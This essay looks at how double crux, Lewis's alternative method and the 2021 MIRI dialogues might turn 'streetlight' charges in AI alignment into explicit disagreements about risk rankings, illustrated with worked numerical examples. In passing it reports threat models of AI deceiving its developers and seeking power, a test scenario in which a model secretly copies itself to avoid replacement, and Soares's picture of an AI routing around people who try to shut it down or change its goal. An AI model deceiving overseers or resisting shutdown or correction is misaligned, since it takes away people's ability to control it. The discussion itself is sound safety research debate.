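# Double crux and structured dialogue as ways to turn streetlight charges in AI alignment into stated disagreements about risk

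## What a streetlight charge says and what can lie beneath it

In double crux, two people who disagree about a question look for another belief on which they differ, one that would change either person's answer if that person changed their mind about it. AI alignment researchers have tried it, along with published dialogues, written responses, moderated discussions and surveys, to work through disagreements about which research is worth doing. Many of those disagreements start from a streetlight charge, the accusation that researchers work on what is easy to study rather than what matters most for safety. Nate Soares made this charge against a range of research plans in 2022, and Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) made it against most of the field.

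The name comes from a fable. A policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight and asks whether he lost them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park but is looking here because the light is better.

Garson O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the streetlight joke to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, where a man who has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue hunts for it in Copley Square. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the methodology of science in 1964 as "the principle of the drunkard's search", and he thought this kind of searching spoiled much of the effort in the behavioural sciences. Noam Chomsky has told it with more sympathy for the drunk, saying that scientists look where the light is because they have no other choice. Both Kaplan's criticism and Chomsky's sympathy turn up in arguments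 about AI.

### Alignment, threat models and risk rankings

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls a system misaligned when its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society more broadly. Sometimes this happens because the system's goal only approximates what the developers wanted, and sometimes because the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game. The worry is that a far more capable system with the wrong goal could cause a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or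 impossible.

AI could do great harm in other ways too, and people classify them differently. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (where they put loss of control) and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind divide them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on technical approaches to the first two. Readers can't tell from that choice alone whether they think those two areas hold most of the danger, or only that technical work has most to offer there.

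A threat model is a specific account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, including what fails, when, and why nobody catches it. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah splits this account into a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. In his view, researchers need the risk model to find solutions at all, and the development model to make those solutions apply to real systems.

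DeepMind's AGI safety team gave a full example in *Clarifying AI X-risk* (November 2022). In its threat model, developers scale up their existing kind of AI model and fine-tune it on human feedback. During that training, a system emerges that plans towards a goal nobody intended and seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. The developers fail to notice because the system deceives them, and society responds inadequately to the warning signs. The team arrived at this account by asking which threat model would most likely be responsible if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe.

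Like that question, a risk ranking leaves aside how likely the catastrophe is. It is how a person divides the total risk from AI among different threat models. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 50% can have identical rankings, so they could agree about what to work on while disagreeing about how much to worry. Other people agree about how much to worry but disagree about what to work on. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces a passage of *The Precipice* in which the philosopher Toby Ord treats an AI system seizing control as the most plausible existential risk from AI. He adds that other threats include a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, and that experts disagree about which threat is greatest.

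Few researchers say in their papers how they rank the risks from AI. A streetlight charge may therefore rest on a ranking that the critic has never stated, and the reply may rest on a different unstated ranking.

### Four things a charge can mean

The word "streetlight" covers at least four complaints. One is that the research being criticized addresses the wrong threat. Andrew Critch made a complaint of this kind, without using the fable, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He argued that alignment research usually concerns one person and one AI system, and that progress there is inadequate for preventing an existential catastrophe because much of the danger arises where many people and institutions deal with many AI systems. He still called the one-to-one work a good first step.

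A different complaint is that the work would not reduce the threat it aims at. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a hypothetical situation to a language model and ask what it would do. It disputes that the answers show how AI agents would behave, agents being language models connected to software that feeds them information and carries out their commands. For example, a questionnaire might tell a model that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself to avoid this, then ask whether it would, yes or no. An agent at work would have to learn of the replacement from a colleague's email, among unrelated messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it whether it would copy itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that the answers are unlikely to represent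 what the agent would do, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum has presented this argument in a talk called *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*. It shares the streetlight name but is a different dispute, mainly about whether a questionnaire is a fair guide to how agents behave. Risk ranking plays a small part, since the paper holds that agents pose much greater risks than language models on their own. But a questionnaire's designer could accept that, agree with the critics about every threat model, and still defend the test.

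A critic may also think the work is sound and addresses a real threat, and object only that too many people already do it. Critch separates this objection from doubts about usefulness by giving each research area two scores, which he calls entirely subjective, one for helpfulness to existential safety and one for neglect. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, gets 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, but its neglect score falls from 8 in 2015 to 6 in 2020 and a forecast 2 in 2030. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, gets only 3 for helpfulness but 8 for neglect in 2020. A newcomer who hears that interpretability is "under the streetlight" needs to know whether the speaker is questioning how helpful it is or how neglected it is.

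Finally, the charge can be that the researcher is avoiding a hard problem. Wentworth describes how people reflexively flinch from problems they see no way to start on. Such a claim may be true, and it may explain much about how a field grows, but it does not settle how valuable the work is. A researcher who avoids a hard problem may end up working on a more important one, and the hardest problem in sight may not matter.

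Only the charge of working on the wrong threat is a disagreement about where the risk lies. Comparing risk rankings can settle that charge but will do little for the other three, and two people can spend a long time comparing rankings before they notice that they already agree on them.

### Putting the charge into numbers

A simple formula helps to tell the cases apart:

value of a project = sum over threats of (share of total risk) × (fraction of that threat the project removes)

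The shares are the person's risk ranking, and the result is the percentage of the total risk that the project would remove. The formula does not include the researcher's motives. A charge of working on the wrong threat is a claim about the shares, and a charge that the work would not help is a claim about the fractions. Crowding also affects the fractions, because an extra researcher enlarges a field of ten people by 10% and a field of a hundred by 1%, and will usually remove less of the threat in the larger field. Effective altruists, who try to compare ways of doing good, multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness. Here the share corresponds to importance, and the fraction covers the other two.

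Ease can count in favour of a line of work, because the same effort may remove a larger fraction of the threat it addresses. A defender can therefore admit to working where progress is easy and still rebut the streetlight charge, provided that threat makes up a large enough share of the total risk.

In an invented dispute between two projects, a critic says the oversight project is searching under the streetlight. That project builds tools for checking AI systems' work, while the theory project studies what it would take for an AI system's goals to stay fixed as its abilities grow. Three threats are at issue. The first is sudden failure, in which a system that looked safe turns against its overseers too quickly for anyone to correct it. The second is a gradual failure of oversight, in which people hand over more and more work that they cannot check, and the errors pile up. The third is misuse,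 in which people deliberately use AI to do great harm.

| | Sudden failure | Gradual failure of oversight | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's share of total risk | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Defender's share of total risk | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Fraction the theory project removes | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Fraction the oversight project removes | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |

Both people accept the last two rows. For the critic, the theory project is worth 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 1.5% of the total risk, and the oversight project is worth 0.2 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.45%. For the defender, the theory project is worth 0.1 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or 0.5%, and the oversight project is worth 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.5%, or 1.35%. Each thinks the other's favourite project is worth roughly a third of their own. To the critic, the defender seems to be avoiding the real problem, and the defender could say the same of the critic,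 even though they agree on everything about the two projects themselves.

In the swap test, the critic and the defender exchange their shares and keep all their other beliefs. The critic now gets 0.5% for theory and 1.35% for oversight and so prefers the oversight project, while the defender now prefers theory. Both verdicts have reversed, so the dispute was about ranking.

In another version of the story, the critic holds the defender's shares of 10/60/30 from the start, but thinks the oversight project would remove only 0.1% of gradual failure, where the defender expects 2%. For the critic, the project is then worth 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.5%, or 0.21%, against 0.5% for theory. The two already rank the risks the same way, so exchanging rankings would not settle the charge. They disagree about the project's effectiveness, and the figure to argue over is the fraction of gradual failure it would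 remove. The critic would prefer the project to theory if their estimate of that fraction rose above about 0.58%.

Real disputes may well involve both kinds of disagreement. If the critic holds both the 70/20/10 ranking and the low opinion of the oversight project, the defender switches to theory after adopting the critic's shares, but the critic still prefers theory, by 0.5% to 0.21%, after adopting the defender's. A conversation about ranking alone could then change the defender's mind but not the critic's.

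Nobody can measure whether a project removes 2% of the risk of sudden failure, so the decimals above are only rough estimates. The sum is also only approximate when the risks are large. Two independent threats of 50% each make a catastrophe 75% likely. Removing one leaves 50%, which cuts the total by a third, although its share was half. With two threats of 5% each, the error is very small. The formula is useful for finding out which number two people disagree about, and rough estimates are enough for that.

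### Four steps

Any method for resolving a streetlight charge can face the same test, which has four steps:

1. Both sides name the threat.
2. Each gives it a weight.
3. They find a claim that would move both.
4. Someone's work or funding changes.

The word "misalignment" is too broad to identify a threat. Two people can use it while one imagines a sudden seizure of power and the other a slow loss of the ability to check anything. Spelling out the threat may also show that they agree. *Clarifying AI X-risk* compared a set of published threat models and found that five of them had the same basic structure, which led the team to suspect that alignment researchers agree more than their disputes suggest. The remaining disagreements were about how hard the alignment problem is and what would count as solving it.

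A weight need not be a precise percentage, but it has to be more specific than "serious", because almost everyone in the field agrees that several threats are serious. The DeepMind team chose a most likely threat model without saying how much likelier it was than the rest. That ranks it above the others, but it isn't enough to work out whether a project aimed at the second most likely one would be more valuable.

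To change both people's minds, a claim has to affect the number they disagree about. In the dispute over ranking, that claim might be that dangerous abilities will arrive with little warning. If the critic came to doubt this, they would move some of their 70% on sudden failure elsewhere, and if the defender came to believe it, they would raise their 10%. In the dispute over effectiveness, the same claim could leave both estimates unchanged, and a trial of the oversight tools would be more useful. In the mixed case, this step can fail even in a friendly conversation, because a claim about ranking may be decisive for one person but irrelevant to the other's estimate.

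A change in work or funding is the easiest step for an outsider to observe, but it requires more than a change of mind. With misuse held at 10%, the critic in the first version of the example prefers the theory project until the share for sudden failure drops below 40%. A critic who lowered that share from 70% to 45% would have conceded a great deal but would still fund the same work. People can also fail to change their work or funding for reasons unrelated to the argument, because they cannot change their skills, jobs and grants as quickly as their opinions. When someone does change direction after a debate, showing that the debate caused the change requires further evidence.

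## Double crux: the method, its critics and the evidence that it works

Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien, its curriculum director, wrote the first full public account of the method in 2016. He thought most arguments go nowhere because people trade conclusions. They repeat their conclusions more loudly, decide that anyone who disagrees must be stupid or biased, or agree to disagree, which avoids conflict but teaches neither side anything.

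In double crux, they look for what the conclusions rest on. Call the disputed belief A. A crux for A is another belief, B, such that a person who stopped believing B would stop believing A too. Sabien's example of A is the claim that middle-school pupils should wear uniforms, and his B is the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Suppose one person believes both claims and the other rejects both, and each would change sides on A after changing sides on B. Then B is a double crux, and the two of them have in effect agreed on a pair of conditionals:

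- If B is true, then A is true.
- If B is false, then A is false.

Sabien counts this as success even while B is unsettled, because both people now agree on what the answer depends on and can check it. Sabien sets the same standard in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, where a pair succeeds once both people accept the same if-then statements. Two researchers could therefore succeed at double crux without either changing an opinion, let alone a research plan.

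Taken literally, the conditionals require A and B to be both true or both false, which is a demanding standard for real beliefs. CFAR does not insist on it. If each person has something like eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough, Sabien advises them to say so and continue in whatever way seems best.

### Prerequisites and steps

Sabien thinks both people need to be able to consider that they might be wrong. They also need good faith, which he defines as assuming that the other person has reasons for their beliefs and that anyone with the same experiences would have come to believe roughly the same things. He also thinks they should accept that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it in practice, and be curious about the truth, or at least about how the other person sees things.

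Double crux is easier when both people have agreed to use it. When only one of them knows the method, a suggestion to talk about underlying reasons can sound like a trap, especially to someone who is already angry. This is a problem with streetlight charges, since the critic usually begins by telling a researcher that their work misses the point.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
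2. Make it concrete, by defining terms and choosing a specific case, preferably a decision about what to do.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes separately, and then they compare lists.
4. Imagine B turning out true, then false, and check that your view of A really would change. CFAR calls this step "resonate".
5. Repeat, moving from B to a further question that is easier to research or test.

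Sabien admits that CFAR teaches the third step least well. Some people can name their cruxes at once, while others feel their position is too basic to break down. He suggests that people who cannot say why they hold a view describe the better future they expect from it and work back to their reasons.

### A streetlight charge taken through the steps

The critic and the defender in the invented dispute over two projects could use double crux. The critic's charge that the oversight project is searching under the streetlight could mean several things, so they replace it with a claim about a decision, A, that the next grant should go to the theory project rather than the oversight project. The critic believes A and the defender does not.

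Each then writes a list of beliefs alone. The critic's list includes that AI systems will become able to overpower their overseers with almost no warning, and the defender's that developers will see years of smaller failures before a catastrophic one. When they compare lists, they notice that these are opposite answers to one question, and they agree on a wording for B: "AI able to overpower its overseers will arrive less than a year after the first clear warning signs."

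They can use their numbers to check whether B is a double crux. The critic would switch to the oversight project if their share for sudden failure dropped below 40%. By the same calculation, the defender, whose share for misuse is 30%, would switch away from it if their share for sudden failure rose above about 34%. Suppose the critic imagines a world with years of warning and finds that their 70% would fall to 30%, while the defender imagines a world with almost no warning and finds that their 10% would rise to 50%. Both would then change their vote on the grant, so B is a double crux.

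If the critic's figure would fall only to 45%, the critic would still fund theory, so B would be a crux only for the defender.

In the last step, they look for something they can check now, such as whether dangerous abilities in existing AI models have tended to appear gradually from one version to the next or all at once. If the critic thinks evidence from existing models doesn't apply to the systems that matter, both sides will have to argue about that before any data can help.

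### Lewis's objections

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, published a critique of double crux in October 2017. He mainly objected that pairs like this critic and defender are unusual. On most hard questions, he thought, a reasonable person's view rests on many considerations, and changing their mind about any one of them would not overturn it. His examples from his own thinking were whether God exists, whether Britain should raise its top rate of tax, and whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, was doing good work.

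A simple calculation illustrates his point. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a research programme is worthwhile, then finds five independent considerations in its favour, each of which doubles the odds. They end at 32 to 1, or about 97% confident. If an opponent refutes one consideration, the odds fall to 16 to 1, or about 94%. The opponent would have to refute all five to return them to even odds. None of the five is a crux, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the opponent's view rested on just one of them.

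One person's crux may not be a crux for the other. Lewis gave the example of a money bet he had made with the researcher Carl Shulman about the quality of MIRI's research. The outcome was something like a crux for Lewis, who expected that if he lost, he would change his mind substantially and come to think well of the work. It was perhaps not a crux for Shulman, who Lewis thought might lose and still have a generally favourable view of MIRI, because that view could depend on other evidence.

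People also differ in resilience, meaning how little new arguments would change their confidence in a belief. Lewis suggested that people who back long shots are often more resilient to later bad news than they were to the first signs of promise. Two people could accept the same bad news about a research programme, and only one would become less confident in it.

Lewis next objected to how the method treats strength of belief. Moving from 49% to 51% counts as changing one's mind, but moving from 51% to 99% usually matters more. He thought he probably differed more from a convinced atheist than from a doubter who leaned slightly towards belief in God. CFAR's steps do allow for differences in confidence, but Lewis replied that people use words like "almost certain" too loosely to say what would separate them from "somewhat confident". He added that if any shift in confidence counts as changing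 one's mind, every consideration becomes a crux and the word means nothing special.

In the comments he proposed a test for reported cruxes. If A is false whenever B is false, nobody should be more confident of A than of B. Suppose someone is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad and names "it would cause a recession" as the crux, but is only 60% sure about the recession. They should then be at most 60% sure that raising taxes is bad. Lewis offered to bet, at 5 to 1, that more than a quarter of the cruxes people reported would fail this test.

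A looser definition would let more beliefs count as cruxes. If giving up B would lower someone's confidence in A only to 50%, then a person who is 60% sure of B can be at most 80% sure of A (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%). The 90% in Lewis's example is still above that limit.

Lewis also suspected that double crux was getting credit for the good habits it requires. Raemon (2017), in *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, had recently listed many of the skills involved, such as noticing that you are arguing to win, letting the other person change their mind without losing face, and turning vague beliefs into predictions. Lewis thought that people with these skills would argue well with or without cruxes.

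Sabien accepted much of the description but not the conclusion. In his experience, people did not adopt the habits when told to directly, but somehow did when told to look for cruxes. He compared this to an experiment on breathing. People who know the experimenter is watching their breath start to breathe oddly, so it's better to tell them the study is about arithmetic.

### Discussing what would move each person most

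Lewis's alternative was to copy what he had seen very good philosophers do:

1. Two people notice that their confidence in some belief differs a lot.
2. Each gives the considerations that seem to them to push hardest one way or the other.
3. They rank these by how much each person's confidence would respond, allowing for resilience and for how far they disagree about each one.
4. They discuss them in that order, moving on when the next topic looks more promising than the current one.

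The two people do not have to find a shared crux, and they can take turns discussing considerations that matter to only one of them. They can also set aside a double crux if neither is likely to change their mind about it. For example, a utilitarian and someone who believes in strict moral duties know that settling which moral theory is right would settle many of their disputes about euthanasia. But they also know that neither will give up a whole theory in one conversation, so they discuss something on which one of them might change their mind.

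Lewis's philosophers stop talking when talk is no longer the best way to learn. If one of them has never met an important argument, that person goes and reads about it. A reader of CFAR's handbook chapter described a discussion in which nobody did this. He and several people who practised double crux had discussed a question like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly. None of them knew the relevant science, and they searched for testable beliefs among what they already knew instead of opening a textbook.

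Sabien thought Lewis's list overlapped with double crux by about 85%. Lewis put the overlap at 25% because he considered the search for one shared belief central to the method, and the philosophers he had in mind do not search for one.

### Tyre's reply

Eli Tyre, who taught double crux at CFAR's workshops and ran practice sessions to improve it, agreed with a good deal of this. He knew the method was hard to use and was not convinced it was the best framework for resolving disagreements. He said people often fail to find a double crux but don't need one, because a single crux, which would change only one person's mind, is already very useful. He more often used a one-sided approach, trying to understand the other person's intuition without asking them to follow any procedure.

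But he disagreed about how rare cruxes are. He argued that a person can have many reasons for a belief and still have a crux, if all the reasons depend on the same background assumption. Tyre believes that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, based on textbooks, school experiments and the general reliability of science. If he found out that he was on the moon, this evidence would no longer be relevant, even though none of it had been refuted. He thought many stubborn disagreements are like this, with two people relying on different background assumptions that neither of them mentions.

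If the five considerations that each doubled the odds are independent, removing one lowers the person's confidence from 97% to 94%. But if all five assume that future AI systems will resemble present ones, dropping that assumption returns the person to even odds.

Tyre had seen something similar in conversation. Two people disagreeing about open borders discovered that one of them thought almost the same number of people would immigrate under open borders as under existing US policy. They settled that question with available statistics and a rough estimate. In another, lightly fictionalised case, someone accepted all the evidence about the harm of global warming but still saw no point in cutting carbon emissions. They expected things to get so bad that only large-scale engineering of the climate would help, so more evidence of harm could never have persuaded them.

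For Tyre, the ideal use of double crux was an on-the-spot disagreement about what to do, between two people with similar goals.

### Which picture fits a risk ranking

Alignment researchers who argue about what to work on do have similar goals, since they mostly want to prevent the same catastrophes. One sceptic in the discussion under Raemon's post said that the disagreements he saw were nearly always too easy for double crux, because people could look up the answer, or too hard, because they depended on values or theories of knowledge. Disagreements about risk rankings seem to fall in between, because they are largely about facts that nobody can look up.

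They also tend to contain assumptions of the moon kind. Whether AI will become dangerous suddenly or gradually affects how much warning people will get, how far experiments on present systems can be trusted, and whether anyone will have a second chance after a failure. A person who changed their mind about this would have to revise most of their ranking at once. That is why a single belief about warning could move the critic by 40 points in the worked example.

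But these assumptions are usually resilient. A researcher who has thought for ten years about how suddenly AI will become powerful has many reasons for their answer, so Lewis's picture applies to that assumption too. Tyre's examples were easier because nobody had built a career on a particular estimate of immigration under open borders, and statistics were available. Raemon's example of a dispute that should have been resolved but wasn't was the long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, much of which concerned how suddenly AI would take off. Raemon suspected that they lacked a common frame for judging the evidence.

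This makes it hard to choose what to discuss. Suppose changing the critic's answer to the big question would move them by 40 points, but an afternoon's talk has only a 2% chance of changing it. The expected movement is 0.8 points. A smaller question that would move them by 5 points, with a 30% chance of success, gives 1.5 points. By Lewis's method, they should discuss the smaller question. But 5 points won't take the critic from 70% to below 40%, so the grant would still go to the same project. Changing the decision would require winning many small arguments or one very difficult one.

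In disputes over risk rankings, Tyre is probably right that cruxes exist, and Lewis is probably right that finding one will seldom change anyone's mind that day. Finding one is still worthwhile, if only because the critic can then stop presenting evidence that the defender would accept without changing position.

### The evidence that it works

Sabien, a CFAR instructor, said in the comments under Lewis's critique that several hundred people had learned double crux at workshops, and well over a thousand if one counted short courses at conferences. He had the impression that more people found it useful than not, but acknowledged that plenty of workshop graduates had struggled and left confused. Tyre, another CFAR instructor, reported that people who came to his full-day sessions became much better at it, judging by his own impression and an unpublished count of conversations that ended in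 resolution. He had seen the method resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases he could recall were between CFAR staff.

Another member of staff supplied figures from a classroom exercise. Participants paired off, found something to disagree about, and tried to double crux for about 20 minutes while instructors walked around and helped. Afterwards they filled in a form, and 124 people's answers gave these results:

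| Participants | Number | Average value of the conversation (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 124 | 7.82 |
| Found a double crux | 61 | 8.08 |
| Did not clearly find one | 63 | 7.56 |
| Found a disagreement easily | 86 | 8.14 |
| Had difficulty finding a disagreement | 38 | 7.08 |
| Found both easily a disagreement and a double crux | 43 | 8.35 |

So 49% said they had found a double crux. Sabien had said that he would value the method highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards dropping it if they could do so in only 10% to 25%. The result is encouraging by that standard, but the participants chose their own topics and judged for themselves whether they had succeeded, and nobody applied anything like Lewis's test of confidence.

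The ratings are weaker evidence for the method. People who found a double crux rated their conversation only about half a point higher than people who did not, while those who easily found something to disagree about rated it a full point higher than those who had difficulty. Among the people who found a disagreement easily, the 43 without a clear double crux must have averaged about 7.9, against 8.35 for the 43 with one. Conversations without a double crux seem to have had most of what people liked, as Lewis would have predicted. People also rated how valuable the conversation felt, not whether their beliefs became more accurate.

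Sabien described one comparison that came closer to an experiment. At a single workshop, Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the group in the usual way. Sabien talked with the other half about how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one needs, without teaching the method. Lewis called this discussion an approximate sham control, like the dummy pill in a drug trial. When the participants later tried to resolve real disagreements, the double crux half did noticeably better.

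Sabien gave no number of participants, no scores and no account of who judged the conversations. He also pointed out that nobody had told his half to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions, a flaw he thought might explain the difference. If so, the comparison supports the second step of the procedure, which people can follow without looking for a crux.

Lewis thought evidence of this sort should not persuade anyone, including CFAR. CFAR's staff had invented the method and benefited from its reputation, and its customers had often paid a good deal to attend and had enjoyed the company. He noted that practitioners of alternative medicine can point to far more satisfied customers. He offered to bet at 3 to 1 that CFAR would publish no peer-reviewed psychology research within two years, and at 4 to 1 that any study that did pass peer review would show no significant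 benefit on an objective measure chosen in advance. One commenter was inclined to bet against him on the results, but thought CFAR could reasonably skip journals, since publishing a study might take 300 hours of useless paperwork.

There seems to be no published trial of double crux. Sabien wrote in the handbook chapter that the technique had met with some preliminary success and "has yet to receive formal study". Public examples are also scarce. One commenter under Raemon's post had tried double crux twice on practical questions, and both times ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, although both people were utilitarians. When he asked for an example of it going well, he received a link to a blog post by Sarah Constantin about a double crux she had held in front of an audience. He thought the post was good, but it summarised the conversation rather than reproducing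 it. Lewis read the same post and could not identify the double crux. One audience member said that the two speakers could have changed each other's minds without coming near any point that mattered to that listener.

### A crux for MIRI's theoretical work

Alignment researchers have also used the idea on their own disagreements. The best documented early case began in September 2018, when Richard Ngo published "Realism about rationality". In the discussion under it, commenters argued about the value of MIRI's mathematical research on agent foundations. They talked about cruxes throughout, though nobody set out to follow CFAR's five steps.

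Ngo thought that behind such research lay a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple formula for an animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, Ngo suggested, the search for an elegant theory of it may be a mistake.

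Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, later wrote that this was not his crux, and that people who thought it was theirs were probably wrong. He himself leaned towards the comparison with fitness, and said that leaning much further towards it would hardly change his view of MIRI's research, since biologists still find fitness worth studying.

Rohin Shah, who doubted that MIRI's theories would affect real AI systems in time, then tried to state the disagreement better. He pointed out that engineers build complicated things in layers. A programmer who adds two numbers in a modern language does not need to think about the circuits underneath, because each layer works almost exactly as the layer above it requires. An imprecise theory can guide people on matters close to it, but its errors become unmanageable when they try to build several layers on top. He therefore proposed that the crux was whether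 any theory of rationality could be "sufficiently precise to build hierarchies of abstraction". He guessed that none could, and that Demski would disagree.

The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* breaks Shah's case into three premises:

- It is very hard to use imprecise theories to build things two or more levels above them.
- Real advanced AI systems are two or more levels above the mathematical theories in question.
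- Those theories will always be too imprecise to bridge the gap.

Daniel Filan, another participant, disputed how much precision people need. He argued that the political theory of liberalism is far from exact, but people have founded governments on it with some success. Shah accepted that such theories can support things one level up but doubted that they could support more. Filan answered that engineers can also allow for errors at the levels below them, as when a computer still works even though some of its transistors may fail.

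Demski replied that he liked the new framing, agreed with Shah's proposed crux and might say more later about the question itself. Another reader afterwards asked whether he had done so.

It is less clear that Shah held the crux he had proposed. Earlier in the same comment he had called a looser version of the question a crux, but he later added a note retracting that. He wrote that changing his mind on the looser version would be a significant update but would not change his view of whether additional MIRI work was more valuable. He did not say whether the note also covered the more precise version further down. Elsewhere in the discussion he said that coming to believe in realism about rationality would bring him closer to accepting MIRI's case, but that he couldn't tell in advance whether he would actually change his mind. That sounds like one of Lewis's strong considerations rather than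 a crux.

The same claim also might not have worked for Shah and people at MIRI other than Demski. *Something like realism about rationality* includes a guess that Demski would reject the premise that the theories must stay imprecise, while Nate Soares and Yudkowsky would reject the premise that imprecise theories are of little use for building things. If that guess is right, settling how precise a theory can be might change Demski's mind but not his colleagues'. According to the page, Ngo and Shah also had different objections, since Ngo doubted that a good theory existed and Shah doubted that it would help.

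All of this was about whether the research would work, which in the formula for a project's value is the fraction of a threat that MIRI's theory could remove. The participants did not give weights to the threats, and danger came up mainly as a side issue. Shah had suggested that Demski might think the usual way of building AI was so likely to end badly that even a slim hope from theory was worth pursuing. Demski said this was the closest of Shah's suggestions to his own view. Shah noted that they disagreed about how bad things would be by default, then set that disagreement aside to concentrate on theory.

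In another comment, Shah said that relying on experiments looks worse if AI development will pass through a sudden jump and people have to get everything right before it, because they won't be able to gather as much evidence in time. This belief bears directly on how he would rank risks, but he added that even this would not convince him that MIRI had the right strategy. It could therefore weaken the case for experiments without being enough to make him favour theory.

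Some years after the post, Ngo wrote that his position had moved dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to the rationality realism he had criticised. When someone asked whether he had written up his reasons, he could only link to the closest thing he had, so it is hard to know whether the search for a crux played any part in the change.

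## Live written dialogue: the 2021 MIRI conversations

Three years after his post on rationality, Ngo discussed some of the same questions directly with Yudkowsky. From September to November 2021, they and at least nine other people typed to one another in chat rooms MIRI set up on Discord, a messaging service. They talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can, and how hard it would be to align. MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and March 2022.

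### The format

Most sessions paired Yudkowsky with one main partner. Soares facilitated Yudkowsky's sessions with Ngo by suggesting topics, calling breaks and sometimes trying to restate one man's position for the other. Soares and Ngo also kept running summaries in a shared document, where others could comment. Other participants included Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded alignment research, and Paul Christiano, who had recently founded the Alignment Research Center. The participants often asked one another about cruxes.

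The only edits MIRI's staff made were to correct typos, reword a few confusing sentences, move some messages so that answers followed questions, and remove the names of people who did not want to be cited. MIRI's index of the series calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Readers could therefore check who had conceded what, whereas Sarah Constantin's readers had only her summary of her double crux.

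When Yudkowsky reread the first log, he noticed that he often seemed to be dodging questions he meant to answer later. He had arrived with guesses about where Ngo was stuck and things he wanted to say about them, while Ngo had arrived with questions. Yudkowsky thought the format would have worked better if both had begun by stating their positions.

He also asked readers not to describe anything in the log as his main argument, because he had chosen his points to suit Ngo and would have made different ones to someone with different sticking points. That is a sensible way to persuade someone, but it makes a crux hard to find, because the points he argued for longest might have little to do with what would change his own mind.

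### The charge behind the conversations

Yudkowsky came to the conversations believing that nearly everyone was working on the wrong things. According to MIRI, he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no research ideas of his own that were likely to change this. He instead suggested general preparations, such as building the capacity to run large alignment experiments in secret and finding exceptional researchers with new approaches. He attacked other people's research more bluntly in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect catastrophe that he published in June 2022.

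In the chats he seldom accused a particular person of wasting their time. The charge followed from his account of the danger, in which methods that work on weak AI systems fail on any system strong enough to matter. One reader who found the arguments convincing wrote that, if they were right, much of what people called alignment research no longer seemed real, yet "a lot of people's jobs and funding rely on these arguments being false".

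### Ngo: could a safe AI do enough?

Yudkowsky expected that once AGI was possible, only a few groups would have it for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would be able to build a version that destroyed the world. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent this. His usual example was to build self-replicating nanotechnology and melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He didn't plan to do this, and said the act he actually had in mind would be easier to align. He used the example to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

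Ngo instead proposed having AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was one of the most dangerous jobs anyone could give an AI, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He said anyone who could do it safely should first do some other pivotal act that needed less alignment. Sixteen minutes into the first session, Ngo wrote, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end."

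This crux strongly affects which research is worth doing. If AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous, learning to supervise moderately capable systems is worthwhile, because those systems will do much of the remaining work. Ngo was optimistic about rewarding AI agents, probably through human feedback, for doing well on limited tasks. If Yudkowsky was right, that research would produce safe systems that were too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

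His reason was that any AI able to carry out a pivotal act must be very good at what he called consequentialism, searching through possible courses of events and choosing those that score highly. Soares explained the danger by comparing a plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. The laser needs ways to refocus in fog and to correct its path when it meets a mirror. People who try to shut the AI down or change its goal are like more fog and mirrors. Soares thought it was very unnatural to ask for a plan that gets around every obstacle except those people.

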